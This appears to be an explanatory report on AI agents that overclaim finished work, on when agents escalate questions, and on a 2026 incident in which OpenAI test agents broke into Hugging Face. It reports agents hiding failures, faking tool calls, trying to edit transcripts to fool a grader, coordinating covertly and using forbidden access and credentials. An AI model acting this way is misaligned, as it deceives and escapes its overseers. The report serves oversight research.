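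Across the studies, agents often presented failed or unfinished work as complete. This happened with models from many developers and without the agents being told to deceive. None of the studies measured how often it happens in a company's daily operations. The closest evidence is Tang and colleagues' analysis of 20,574 coding sessions, cited by Smyth and colleagues. Inaccurate self-reporting made up 23% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour identified in those sessions, so this figure is not the share of all sessions that contained it.

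### Possible causes

Training may be one reason agents overstate how much work they have finished. Developers reward a model when a grader, either a person or a program, rates its work highly. If the grader relies on the final answer, a convincing claim of complete work may score as well as the work itself, and an honest admission that work is unfinished may score lower. Smyth and colleagues describe two ways this could produce overclaiming. In the first, the grader mistakes some unfinished work for finished work and so rewards false claims. In the second, the training tasks are easy enough that the model always does what it reports. Training then doesn't favour doing the work over merely claiming to have done it, and the difference appears only when a later task is tedious.

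The evidence for this explanation is indirect. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. In Guo and colleagues' tasks, GPT-5, whose developers had also worked to reduce deception, never hid the failure when the document did not exist, but hid it in 72.5% of the tasks where the document existed and the agent had no tool to download it. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench misled readers about 94% of their incomplete reviews. This pattern would make sense if training had taught the models to admit particular kinds of failure. To establish the cause, however, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with different rewards, and none of these studies did that.

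There is better experimental evidence that rigid output formats contribute to hidden failures, because agents hid a smaller share of their failures when Guo and colleagues removed the format. An agent that may answer only A, B, C or D cannot follow the instruction and also explain that the file would not open. Forms with required fields prevent misunderstandings between organisations, but they can create the same problem. If the insurer's form has a box for the repair cost and none for "could not open the photographs", the agent may enter a cost it has no basis for. Adding such a box seems sensible, though Guo and colleagues did not test it. Formats cannot be the whole explanation, since the three models still hid about half to three-quarters of their failures without one.

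A third possibility is honest error. An agent may receive a brief error message in the middle of a long job, treat it as minor and carry on. Guo and colleagues consider this plausible, but some of their records are hard to explain this way. In one, the agent searched for the dose of a drug, logged "Dose found: None" and then reported a specific dose. Explicitly telling the agents to report anomalies also cut hidden failures by 33 to 48 points, which counts against simple error because the instruction would not have had that effect if the agents had been unable to notice the failures.

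Miscounting cannot explain much of the overclaiming in OverclaimBench either, because agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. Some false claims fall between a lie and an oversight. Advani found that when Qwen3-Max-Thinking falsely claimed success, it had often argued in its reasoning that the action should have worked, but had not checked whether it did.

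Honest error is a more convincing explanation for an inaccurate report when the agent cannot see the result. The AgentSWE builders could not see the hidden cases on which their products failed. An agent that edits a sales page cannot tell from the page whether more customers will buy. Training agents to be more honest would do little in such cases, because the agent may already be reporting exactly what its evidence suggests.

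### Whether to call it deception

Deceiving someone ordinarily means trying to make them believe something false, but the inequality in Guo and colleagues' definition has no term for what the agent knew or intended. An agent that overlooked an error message would satisfy it as fully as one that forged a medical record. The researchers partly acknowledge this when they say the behaviour emerges without a malicious policy and can arise without any objective to deceive.

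There is a case for calling this deception. The user ends up with the same false belief whether or not the agent meant to mislead, and usually cannot investigate the agent's aims. Some of the behaviour is also hard to describe in neutral terms. An agent that could not download a document does more than leave out a fact if it writes a substitute, saves it under the original's name and analyses it as if it were genuine. Even so, the record shows only that information about the failure reached the agent and that the report omitted it. The agent may have been completing the expected sequence of steps rather than trying to mislead.

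The choice of word affects which remedies seem adequate. If agents only overlook failures, clearer error messages and better forms should help, and the errors will not shift to avoid a new check. An agent that aimed to mislead might behave well wherever it expected a check and mislead elsewhere. These studies do not establish that agents aim to mislead, so "overclaiming" is the safer general term. It describes a mismatch between the report and the record, which an outsider can verify, without assuming anything about intent.

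### Checking against a source the agent did not write

The main remedy is to compare the report with evidence that the agent did not produce. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested this with an agent that repeatedly edited a website to increase signups. A simulation of users calculated the signups after each change. The simulation ran on a separate network, and the researchers checked before every run that the agent could not reach it.

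They compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change. The first relied on the agent's claim. The second used a stronger model as a judge, which had access to the files, the changes and its earlier decisions but not the signups. The third kept a change only if signups had risen. They ran each method three times, with six changes per run.

The agent claimed an improvement after each of the 54 changes, but 56% of the changes had brought none, so its claims gave no information about which changes to keep. In one run, signups rose from 33 to 104 over the first three changes and then fell to 91 over the next three, but the agent reported an improvement after each of the six.

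The judge was more critical but often wrong. It accepted 40% of the changes that did not help and rejected 37.5% of those that did. For example, it approved a new banner and list of benefits as a clean improvement, but signups fell by 23. The judge could see the page but not how users would respond to it. Average final signups were 77 with the agent's own claims, 87 with the judge and 113 with the outside check. The outside check accepted no harmful changes, but only because it used the same measure that the researchers used to define harm.

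Its advantage over the judge disappeared in a second task, where success meant meeting five requirements, such as including an email field and keeping the text between 40 and 80 words. The judge could check all five from the page, and it accepted no useless changes. The agent's own claims were still useless as a filter, and half of the changes accepted on the basis of those claims brought no progress. An independent reader of the finished work can therefore be enough when success can be verified from the work itself.

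Park and Choi are independent researchers who describe their study as a pilot. They tested one agent model on two small tasks and changed their definition of a false improvement after drafting their plan, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The contrast between the two tasks is more persuasive, because the same judge failed when the result was hidden and succeeded when it was visible.

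Advani's results show that visible evidence is not always enough to tell false successes from real ones. Five language models acted as judges, reading customer-service conversations and trying to tell the two apart. Advani measured them by AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. The best judge scored 0.64, where random guessing scores 0.5, and giving the judges the full task specification did not help. They tended to trust confident language and rated honest admissions of failure as less successful than false claims of success, so an operator that scored its agents with such a judge would favour the ones that overclaimed.

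A simple statistical program that looked for telltale words did better, scoring 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. If people reviewed the 10% of conversations it ranked most suspicious, they would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge. Half of the conversations they reviewed would be false alarms. The program also became much less accurate when Advani moved it between airline and retail conversations, and rewording a message could make it misclassify a conversation. It can help an operator decide which cases to check, but someone still has to look in the database.

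In Advani's study, agents presented only 3% of their failures as successes in phone support, where the simulated customer could check the state of the device. The shares were 45% and 47% in the airline and retail conversations, where only the agent could act on the system. Advani warns that phone support was the only setting of its kind and differed in other ways too. The difference is still some reason to give the person affected by the work a way to test the result.

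Comparing an agent's report with a record of its actions proves little if the agent can alter that record, so any independent source has to be one the agent can't change. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test in July 2026. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear signs of faked tool calls.

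The source also has to measure what the principal wants. When Park and Choi's agent removed the email verification step, signups rose and the outside check approved the change. The judge rejected it because it would only add unverified accounts. An insurer that checked estimates only against the roofer's final bill could make a similar mistake, because a roofer who skipped half the repair would also send a low bill.

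### What a report alone is worth

The value of a report that the work is finished depends on how often the agent succeeds as well as on how honestly it reports failure. Suppose that an agent completes a share s of its tasks and always reports those successes, and that it presents a share f of its failures as successes. The probability that a report of success is true is then

s / (s + (1 − s)f)

In Advani's airline and retail conversations, agents succeeded 78% of the time and presented 47% of their failures as successes. A claim of success would therefore be true about 88% of the time. If the same agents took on harder work and succeeded only 30% of the time, but still presented 47% of their failures as successes, that figure would fall to 48%. The reports could be worded identically in both cases, so a principal who does not know how difficult the task is for the agent cannot tell which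 figure applies.

The OverclaimBench results are worse. Agents admitted leaving files unopened in 152 of the 1,140 reviews. They had opened every file in at most 366 (37%) of the other 988. The researchers asked agents to describe the scope of their reviews, but that was not enough to make the descriptions reliable.

The builders' reports in AgentSWE suggest that an admission of failure deserves more trust than a claim of success. The insurer benefits only if it receives the admission, and an assessor paid only for completed estimates has little reason to pass it on, or to choose an agent that admits failure.

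Further delegation does not solve the problem. In a separate experiment of 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited sub-agents. Agents that had to delegate were more likely to open every file, but when their reviews were still incomplete, they failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Smyth and colleagues also quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The assessor's agent could therefore repeat a false claim by the subcontractor's agent, and the insurer would have no record from either firm to check it against.

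An insurer could adapt OverclaimBench's use of planted defects to test the assessor without access to its systems. It could occasionally send the assessor a claim for a roof that the insurer's own inspector had already examined, and check whether the estimate included the known damage. Over many claims, this would show how often the estimates miss damage, although a miss could come from poor image analysis as easily as from unopened photographs. To find out whether the estimate for any other roof was sound, the insurer would still have to examine the photographs itself or send someone to look at the roof.

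## When agents and their operators pass a problem upward

An agent that meets an obstacle can escalate it instead of hiding it or giving up. Escalating means passing a decision, doubt or problem up to someone with the authority to settle it. Suppose a shadow hides one corner of the roof in the homeowner's photographs. The subcontractor's agent has to notice that it can't see the corner and decide that this is worth raising. It then needs a channel to the assessor's agent. The question also has to reach someone with the authority to settle it, such as a claims handler at the insurer, who can ask the homeowner for another photograph. The answer has to come back before the insurer pays the claim. If any of these steps fails, the insurer pays on an estimate made without seeing the whole roof.

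### Noticing that something is missing

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice gaps in their instructions. The researchers took 300 software and database tasks that leading models could mostly solve, and removed, made vague or contradicted three to five pieces of information in each. One task, for example, asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The researchers call these gaps blockers, and made sure that agents could not guess or look up the missing information.

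Most blockers became visible only during the work. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 raised 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. An operator therefore cannot solve the problem by making its agent ask all its questions at the start.

The agents could ask questions of a simulated colleague, played by another language model. It supplied the missing information when asked about a blocker and otherwise replied "irrelevant question". According to Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the instructions told the agents that this colleague was available and that they should ask about anything they could not resolve themselves.

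With complete information, the four models in the main experiment solved 75% to 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to judge for themselves when to ask, they solved 4% to 24%.

| Model | Blockers it asked about | Questions aimed at a blocker | Questions per software task | Questions per database task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 18% | 56% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4% |
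| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 53% | 1.8 | 1.7 | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 39% | 2.7 | 6.6 | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 40% | 4.7 | 4.5 | 24% |

The two GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task, although the average task had almost four blockers. Gemini asked plenty of questions about databases, but many were too broad to get an answer. In a later table of ten models, GPT-5.5 did best. Its questions covered 53% of the blockers, and it solved 29% of the tasks.

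The fall in success exaggerates how badly the agents judged, because an agent could solve a task only by resolving every blocker in it. An agent that catches each of four independent blockers half the time will catch all four in about 6% of attempts, and one that catches each 80% of the time will catch all four in 41%. The simulated colleague was also stricter than most real ones. It rejected about 9% of valid questions in a validation test, and it answered a question that covered two blockers as if it covered one. The share of blockers that agents asked about is therefore a better guide to their judgement than the share of tasks they solved. For these four models, that share was at best about half.

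Agents that notice a problem do not always ask about it. Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify the agents' failures, and one category covered database tasks in which the agent pursued the wrong goal or invented information. Claude Opus 4.6 had 20 such failures while the colleague was available, and in 8 of them it submitted its answer despite explicit evidence that the answer was wrong. The sample is small, but it suggests that better detection of gaps would not be enough.

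### Judging whether to ask

Asking takes someone's time, so an agent should not raise every doubt. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a rule for when it should. Let p be the probability that the agent's decision is right, c_w the cost of a wrong decision and c_l the cost of the labour needed to answer a question. Acting costs (1 − p)c_w on average and asking costs c_l, so the agent should ask when

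(1 − p)c_w > c_l, or equivalently 1 − p > c_l / c_w

Suppose an error in the repair estimate costs $500 and a question costs $20. The agent should ask if its chance of being wrong is above 20/500, or 4%. At a 10% chance, acting without asking costs $50 on average, so the agent should ask. At 2%, acting costs $10 on average, so the agent should go ahead.

The rule assumes that whoever answers is always right. If that person is wrong 5% of the time, asking costs $20 plus an expected $25 in errors, and the threshold rises to 9%. Passing the question through several parties to reach the right person also raises the threshold. If three parties each spend $20 handling the question, asking costs $60 and the agent should act unless its chance of error is above 12%.

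An agent also has to know how likely it is to be wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in this estimate, in either direction, raises the expected cost. If an agent is meant to pass a problem upward once its chance of error reaches 4%, but it overestimates its accuracy by ten percentage points, it will keep acting until its real chance of error reaches 14%.

The researchers tested eight models on records of human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or whether readers found a comment toxic. A model first predicted the outcome, then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. In most runs it also received a hint with a stated accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had been approved. By varying this accuracy, they could estimate the point at which each model escalated half the time.

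That point was 53% accuracy for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, 81% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B and 91% for GPT-5-nano. Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B would have escalated more than half the time even at 100% accuracy, according to the lines the researchers fitted to the results. Neither a model's size nor its developer predicted its threshold. The models had no information about costs in these runs, so none of the thresholds was wrong in itself. But an assessor that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini could send the insurer far fewer questions without changing its agent's instructions, and the insurer might take the drop as a sign of better work.

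The researchers also removed the hints and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Averages concealed some of the errors. GPT-5-mini's estimate of its overall accuracy was 80%, close to the actual 78%, but its estimates were 38 points too low for some loan decisions and 27 points too high for some toxic comments. An operator would therefore have to test an agent on each kind of work it does.

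### When someone else pays for the mistake

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju assume that one person bears both costs. When work crosses an organisational boundary, different people often bear them. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, extends the rule to that case.

Suppose that the assessor pays the full cost of asking but bears only a share s of the cost of an error, because the insurer and the homeowner bear the rest. The assessor saves money by asking only when

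1 − p > c_l / (s × c_w)

If the assessor bears a tenth of the $500, an error costs it $50 and its threshold is 20/50, or 40%. At a 20% chance of error, acting costs the assessor $10 on average and asking costs it $20, so it acts. But acting costs all the parties together $100 on average, and the insurer and the homeowner bear $90 of that. The assessor's interest conflicts with the parties' combined interest in this way whenever the chance of error is between 4% and 40%. If the assessor's share were below 4%, an error would cost it less than $20, so it would never save money by asking, even if it were certain the estimate was wrong.

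The assessor can set its agent's threshold at 40% through the model it chooses, the instructions it gives or the number of staff it makes available to answer questions. The insurer would see only that the agent rarely asked questions.

The insurer could correct this by making the assessor liable for more of the error, or by paying part of the cost of asking. If the insurer paid $18 of every $20, the assessor would compare $2 with $50 and its threshold would return to 4%. If the insurer paid the whole $20, the assessor would have no financial reason to hold back even trivial questions.

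The calculation also applies when the operator's staff, rather than its agent, discover the problem. Suppose the assessor learns that its agent has been misreading photographs for a month. Telling the insurer takes little time, but the assessor may lose the contract, and that loss belongs in c_l. The assessor could then be better off staying silent at any probability of error. Companies face the same conflict when they decide whether to notify each other after an incident, which is one reason for legal duties to notify.

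The 40% is an illustration, since no source gives real values for these shares, and a firm that values its reputation bears more of the cost of an error than its contract requires. But the direction of the effect depends only on the operator bearing a smaller share of the cost of an error than of the cost of asking.

### A channel for the question

The Agent2Agent protocol gives agents run by different organisations a standard way to pause a task and ask the caller for what they need. Its developers froze version 1.0 in March 2026, and version 1.0.1 followed in May. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) lists nine task states. "Submitted" and "working" describe a task in progress, while "completed", "failed", "canceled" and "rejected" are final. "Input required" and "auth required" interrupt the task until the caller responds, and the ninth state is a technical placeholder.

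The subcontractor's agent could set its task to "input required" and attach a message asking for a clearer photograph. The "auth required" state is for a step that exceeds the agent's authority. The assessor's agent, with a spending limit of $500, would use it to request approval for a $900 drone survey. A draft extension to the Model Context Protocol has a similar "input_required" status, so a tool could also pause for an answer.

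These states help only if the agent notices the problem and decides to raise it. An agent that guesses at the hidden corner will mark its task "completed", and its caller will receive the same status as if the agent had examined the roof properly.

### When the party above is another agent

The subcontractor's question goes to the assessor's agent, which may be unable to answer it. If the question is a request for authorisation, A2A lets the agent pass it upward. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that builds identity software for agents, explains that the caller is responsible for obtaining the authorisation. If the caller is an agent working on a task for someone else, it can set its own task to "auth required" too. Each agent in the chain can do the same until the request reaches a person.

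Each agent on the route needs software that handles the pause. AG2, a framework for building agents, presents the "auth required" state to the calling program as an error. The program has to catch the error, supply the credentials through a separate channel and try again. If the assessor's developers did not write this step, the request could stop at their agent and never reach the insurer.

An agent in the middle may also answer a question it should have passed on. The assessor's agent could tell the subcontractor's agent to assume that the hidden corner matches the rest of the roof. To the subcontractor, this would look like a successful escalation, but the insurer would never learn about the question. The protocol does not define who has enough authority to answer, so the insurer would have to agree with the assessor in advance which questions must reach a person.

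Even a person who receives the request may know too little to decide well. AGNTCY points out that an A2A message has no field naming the operation the caller wants, so the receiving agent must infer it from free text. The person approving the request needs to know both the original aim and the specific action. The insurer's claims handler knows why the insurer opened the claim, but learns about the drone survey from a message that other agents may have reworded. The experiment by Sun and colleagues showed that a binding condition can easily become a formality in such a message.

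A2A also does not define what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how anyone can revoke it. Under its draft specification, the pause alone authorises nothing, and agents must not assume that an approval covers later messages in the same task unless the software, the issuer of the credential or an extension provides for this. If the claims handler approves one drone survey and bad weather forces a second flight, the firms need their own rule on whether the approval still applies.

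### Getting an answer in time

A caller has several ways to learn that a task has paused. Ghumare explains that in A2A's default mode, a call does not return until the task finishes or is interrupted. This works for a short job, but the connection may time out during a long one. The caller can instead check the task at intervals, keep a stream of updates open, or register a web address to which the other agent sends changes. If the insurer's agent checks once an hour, a question may wait an hour before anyone knows about it, and these delays would add up if every handover relied on intermittent checks.

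In AGNTCY's own software, an administrator can mark a tool as "Needs Approval", and each attempt to use it then sends a notification to a person's registered device. The agent waits only a short time. AGNTCY proposes replacing this wait with A2A's pause, which can last much longer and pass through several organisations. The approver would then see both the objective and the requested action. Some parts of this design do not exist yet, including a standard authorisation tied to one task.

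A longer pause gives people time to answer but holds up the homeowner's claim, so the insurer needs a rule for what the agent does if no one answers. The agent could reasonably leave the estimate marked as incomplete, since the insurer can add the missing corner later. If the agent treated silence as permission, it could commit the insurer to a payment that is hard to recover.

### Too many questions, and what improves them

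Agents can also fail by asking too much. An agent that asks about every photograph returns the work to the people who delegated it, and their capacity to review questions is limited. Trinh and colleagues score agents on both failures with a measure called Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the share of blockers an agent asks about and the share of its questions that are aimed at a blocker:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

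Recall is the share of blockers the agent found, and precision is the share of its questions that were useful. An agent that found 80% of the blockers by asking 50 questions, only 8% of them useful, would score 14.5%. The score gives recall and precision equal weight, which suits a general benchmark. For a particular job, the balance should depend on how much harm an error would do and how much trouble a question would cause.

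One easy remedy is to tell the agent those costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that a wrong decision cost four times as much as escalating, which meant the models should escalate whenever the stated accuracy was below 75%. The researchers also varied whether the models reasoned at length before deciding. The table gives the share of decisions to act or escalate that followed this rule.

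| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs was enough to help GPT-5-mini, but it made almost no difference to Qwen3.5-9B unless that model also reasoned. Even with the best combination, GPT-5-mini made the wrong choice about one time in eight.

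Training had a larger effect. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that read the accuracy from the hint and compared the two expected costs. The model then made the right choice almost every time, including on film recommendations, which were not in its training. When the researchers removed the hints, however, it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and used that in the calculation. Its decisions were right about 84% of the time across all cost ratios, but only 48% to 68% of the time when an error cost four times as much as a question. The training had taught the model to apply the rule but not to estimate its own accuracy, which an agent looking at a photograph of a roof would have to do because it has no hint.

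Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench*, trained a model, Qwen3 32B, to find the gaps itself. It earned 0.3 points for each question aimed at a blocker, lost 0.1 for each useless or repeated one, and received a final reward for the share of blockers it had found. Leaving the final reward aside, a question was worth asking if it had more than a one-in-four chance of being useful. They report that Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks, and that training on one type of task also improved questions on the other. Each test used only 30 new tasks, and the training required a complete list of blockers, which an operator would not have for ordinary work.

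A model's uncertainty while it works may be a useful warning too. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) proposes "Bayesian self-escalation", in which a small model can hand a task to a stronger one partway through its answer. At each step, software uses signals such as how evenly the small model spreads its probability over possible next words to update the estimated probability that the finished answer will be right. If that estimate falls too low, the software transfers the task.

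Shaikh tested the full method only in a simulation, and tested a simplified version on one pair of coding models with 257 short programming tasks. The small model solved 62.3% of the tasks and the large one 80.9%. With handovers partway through an answer, the pair solved 74.7% while generating about as much text as the small model alone. Software that waited for each complete answer before deciding whether to hand the task over needed 41% more text than the small model alone to reach a similar result. Neither model could solve 43 of the tasks, so handing those over did not help.

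The method works less well when a model is confidently wrong. In the simulation, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7% when 30% of the failing cases gave the same signals as successes, and the number of handovers fell even though more were needed. The method also requires access to the model's word probabilities, which many hosted services do not provide. It passes the work to a more capable model, which may be no better able to tell what the homeowner's policy covers or to authorise a payment.

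With fixed triggers, the agent does not have to judge its own work. In Shaikh's simulation, handing over whenever uncertainty passed a fixed level gave 91.0% accuracy, compared with 96.0% for the full method at about the same cost. The fixed trigger reached 95.6% at slightly higher cost, so much of the full method's advantage depended on the budget. A simple formula that ignored the value of waiting for more evidence handed over 68% of the questions, compared with 40% for the full method, and was less accurate and more expensive.

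AGNTCY's "Needs Approval" rule is another kind of fixed trigger, which depends on the tool the agent wants to use, not on how confident the agent is. AGNTCY gives no figures for how many mistakes such rules stop or how much routine work they interrupt. The insurer could require approval for every payment above $5,000, and the rule would apply even if the agent saw nothing wrong. But it would also stop sound payments, and it would let through a $3,000 payment for a roof with a hidden corner.

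## How long it took to learn of the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion within about two and a half days. OpenAI ran the agents and held records of their actions and reasoning, but took nine days to learn that they were responsible.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was the agents' developer, operator and principal, and it was running them in an internal test with many of its usual safeguards switched off. Most of the other known incidents of 2026 also happened in tests or internal runs, so they can't show how often an agent working for a customer would do such things. The Hugging Face case can still show how long discovery takes, because OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside investigators published detailed accounts of it.

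### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August traces the agents' behaviour back to the spring. OpenAI intended most of its agents to work alone, and many to work without internet access. In May, some agents began leaving messages for one another on an internal service that supplied them with software. On 26 May, some reached the public internet and used other people's exposed login tokens to create repositories on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this activity to the July intrusion.

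Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed the forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a test in which agents must find and exploit flaws in software, and saw that the agents were using the software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI doesn't say why, but the staff may have thought signs of hacking were normal in a test that required it.

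The agents' activity then overloaded the service, which failed late on 4 July. While restoring it, responders found that agents had gained administrator access. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it with tighter controls. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the software, about the flaw the agents had used. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a few minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July.

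The leaders in charge of the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. They fixed a security flaw without addressing the agents' cooperation. OpenAI's staff noticed the problem several times, but what they knew did not reach the people who could have kept the tests from resuming, even though all of this happened inside one company.

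OpenAI's two accounts of 26 August differ on these failures. The technical report says the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they "should have". The second wording fits the dates better, because the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the intrusion and responders had correctly identified the alert's source.

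### From the intrusion to its disclosure

The agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's servers early on Saturday 11 July. The last action Hugging Face recovered was on the afternoon of Monday 13 July. Its automated detection system, which uses a language model to separate real threats from routine alerts, had flagged the intrusion.

Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company did not know which model had powered them. It had informed law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access tokens. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the attacker only as an "AI agent framework".

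OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company knew then that OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems. Agents were attacking its research infrastructure, separately from the intrusion at Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, there would have been no alert, and OpenAI might have had to wait for Hugging Face to trace that intrusion. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

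The two companies connected their incidents on 20 July. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored in an account on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them because of its own incident. It had also found the same account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives a similar account based on a talk by OpenAI in August, but dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July.

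OpenAI announced its part in the attack the next day. In this first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the alert on 19 July, but readers could have concluded that OpenAI had discovered the attack on Hugging Face by itself.

The agents also used other organisations' systems. The table separates these events because the companies learned of them at different times.

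| Date and place of the action | Who noticed first | When OpenAI knew | When the affected party learned of it | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May, new repositories on Hugging Face | A team at OpenAI noticed forbidden internet access | Late May for the internet access; no published date for the repositories | No published date | By 26 August |
| From 9 July, a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service | Hugging Face, while it was stopping the intrusion | No published date | No published date | Late July |
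| 9–13 July, a user's account on a storage service that OpenAI does not name | Both companies found it while investigating | By 20 July | No published date; OpenAI was notifying service owners by 28 July | 28 July |
| 11–13 July, Hugging Face's internal systems | Hugging Face | 20 July | Hugging Face discovered it by 13 July and learned who was responsible on 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |

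The gaps in the table mostly concern smaller parties. In its 28 July update, OpenAI counted four accounts on four services that its agents had used during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more in other tests. It promised to keep notifying the owners of the services. But the people whose accounts the agents used may hear nothing unless the services pass on the message. They are in a similar position to the homeowner in the insurer's chain.

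Discovery took longer in an Australian case, which a parliamentary hearing discussed in October. An OpenAI agent reached the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government heard on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event. OpenAI therefore took at least six weeks to find out, and the government heard at least ten days after that. Better monitoring could have shortened only the first delay, because the second depended on how quickly OpenAI passed on what it knew.

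### Which records made a reconstruction possible

Hugging Face needed records from outside its own systems to reconstruct the attack, because the agents had worked from a base on another company's infrastructure. While stopping the intrusion, its staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from that base. By matching these with its own logs, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July, or one every 22 seconds on average. Schneier (2026) reproduces the summary of the resulting timeline in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

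Press accounts did not always make clear what the count of 17,600 actions covers. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) reported that an agent was inside the system for two and a half days before it carried out the 17,600 actions. Hugging Face's count covers the whole campaign, including those days and the earlier steps outside its systems.

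Hugging Face used language models to analyse the logs because people would have taken days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests. The requests contained real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own computers and finished within hours. An organisation without such a model, or the computers to run it, would have learned the extent of the damage later.

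These logs were better evidence of what the agents did than of why. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test. The outside investigators, who had access to the agents' written reasoning, reached a different conclusion. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within hours of starting a new message board on 8 July, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. But they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program worked, so that they could deceive it. OpenAI's version of the program did not make this check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

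Hugging Face also could not tell from the outside how many agents took part. Its summary describes a single agent, but Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. One agent often assigned work to the others, and some of them passed parts of it on. Hugging Face could have blocked every action on its own servers without learning that hundreds of agents at OpenAI were sharing Hugging Face credentials.

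Wijk and Cotra work for the evaluation organisation METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. This was much more access than outsiders usually get, but the data left out a small part of the relevant activity. The investigators also had so much data to examine that they relied heavily on AI agents they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions.

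Their work does not establish when OpenAI knew what. It focused on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July, and its terms excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation process. The dates of the missed warnings therefore come from OpenAI alone. They are credible, because OpenAI had little reason to invent warnings that it had failed to act on. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI disclosed every warning it missed. Willison's timeline cannot confirm this, because it comes from OpenAI's own talk.

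The agents had also tried to falsify the evidence. They looked for ways to edit or delete their transcripts because they expected the scoring program to read them. The faked tool calls described earlier came from these attempts, though Wijk and colleagues saw them only on a small scale. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors use. Both findings could be correct if the agents could not alter the source of those logs.

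OpenAI could also have lost the earlier messages. Rebuilding the software service cleared the message board, but responders had preserved the old storage when they took the service offline on 5 July, which is probably why OpenAI could later date messages from May. A routine repair that wiped the storage would have removed much of the evidence before anyone knew it mattered.

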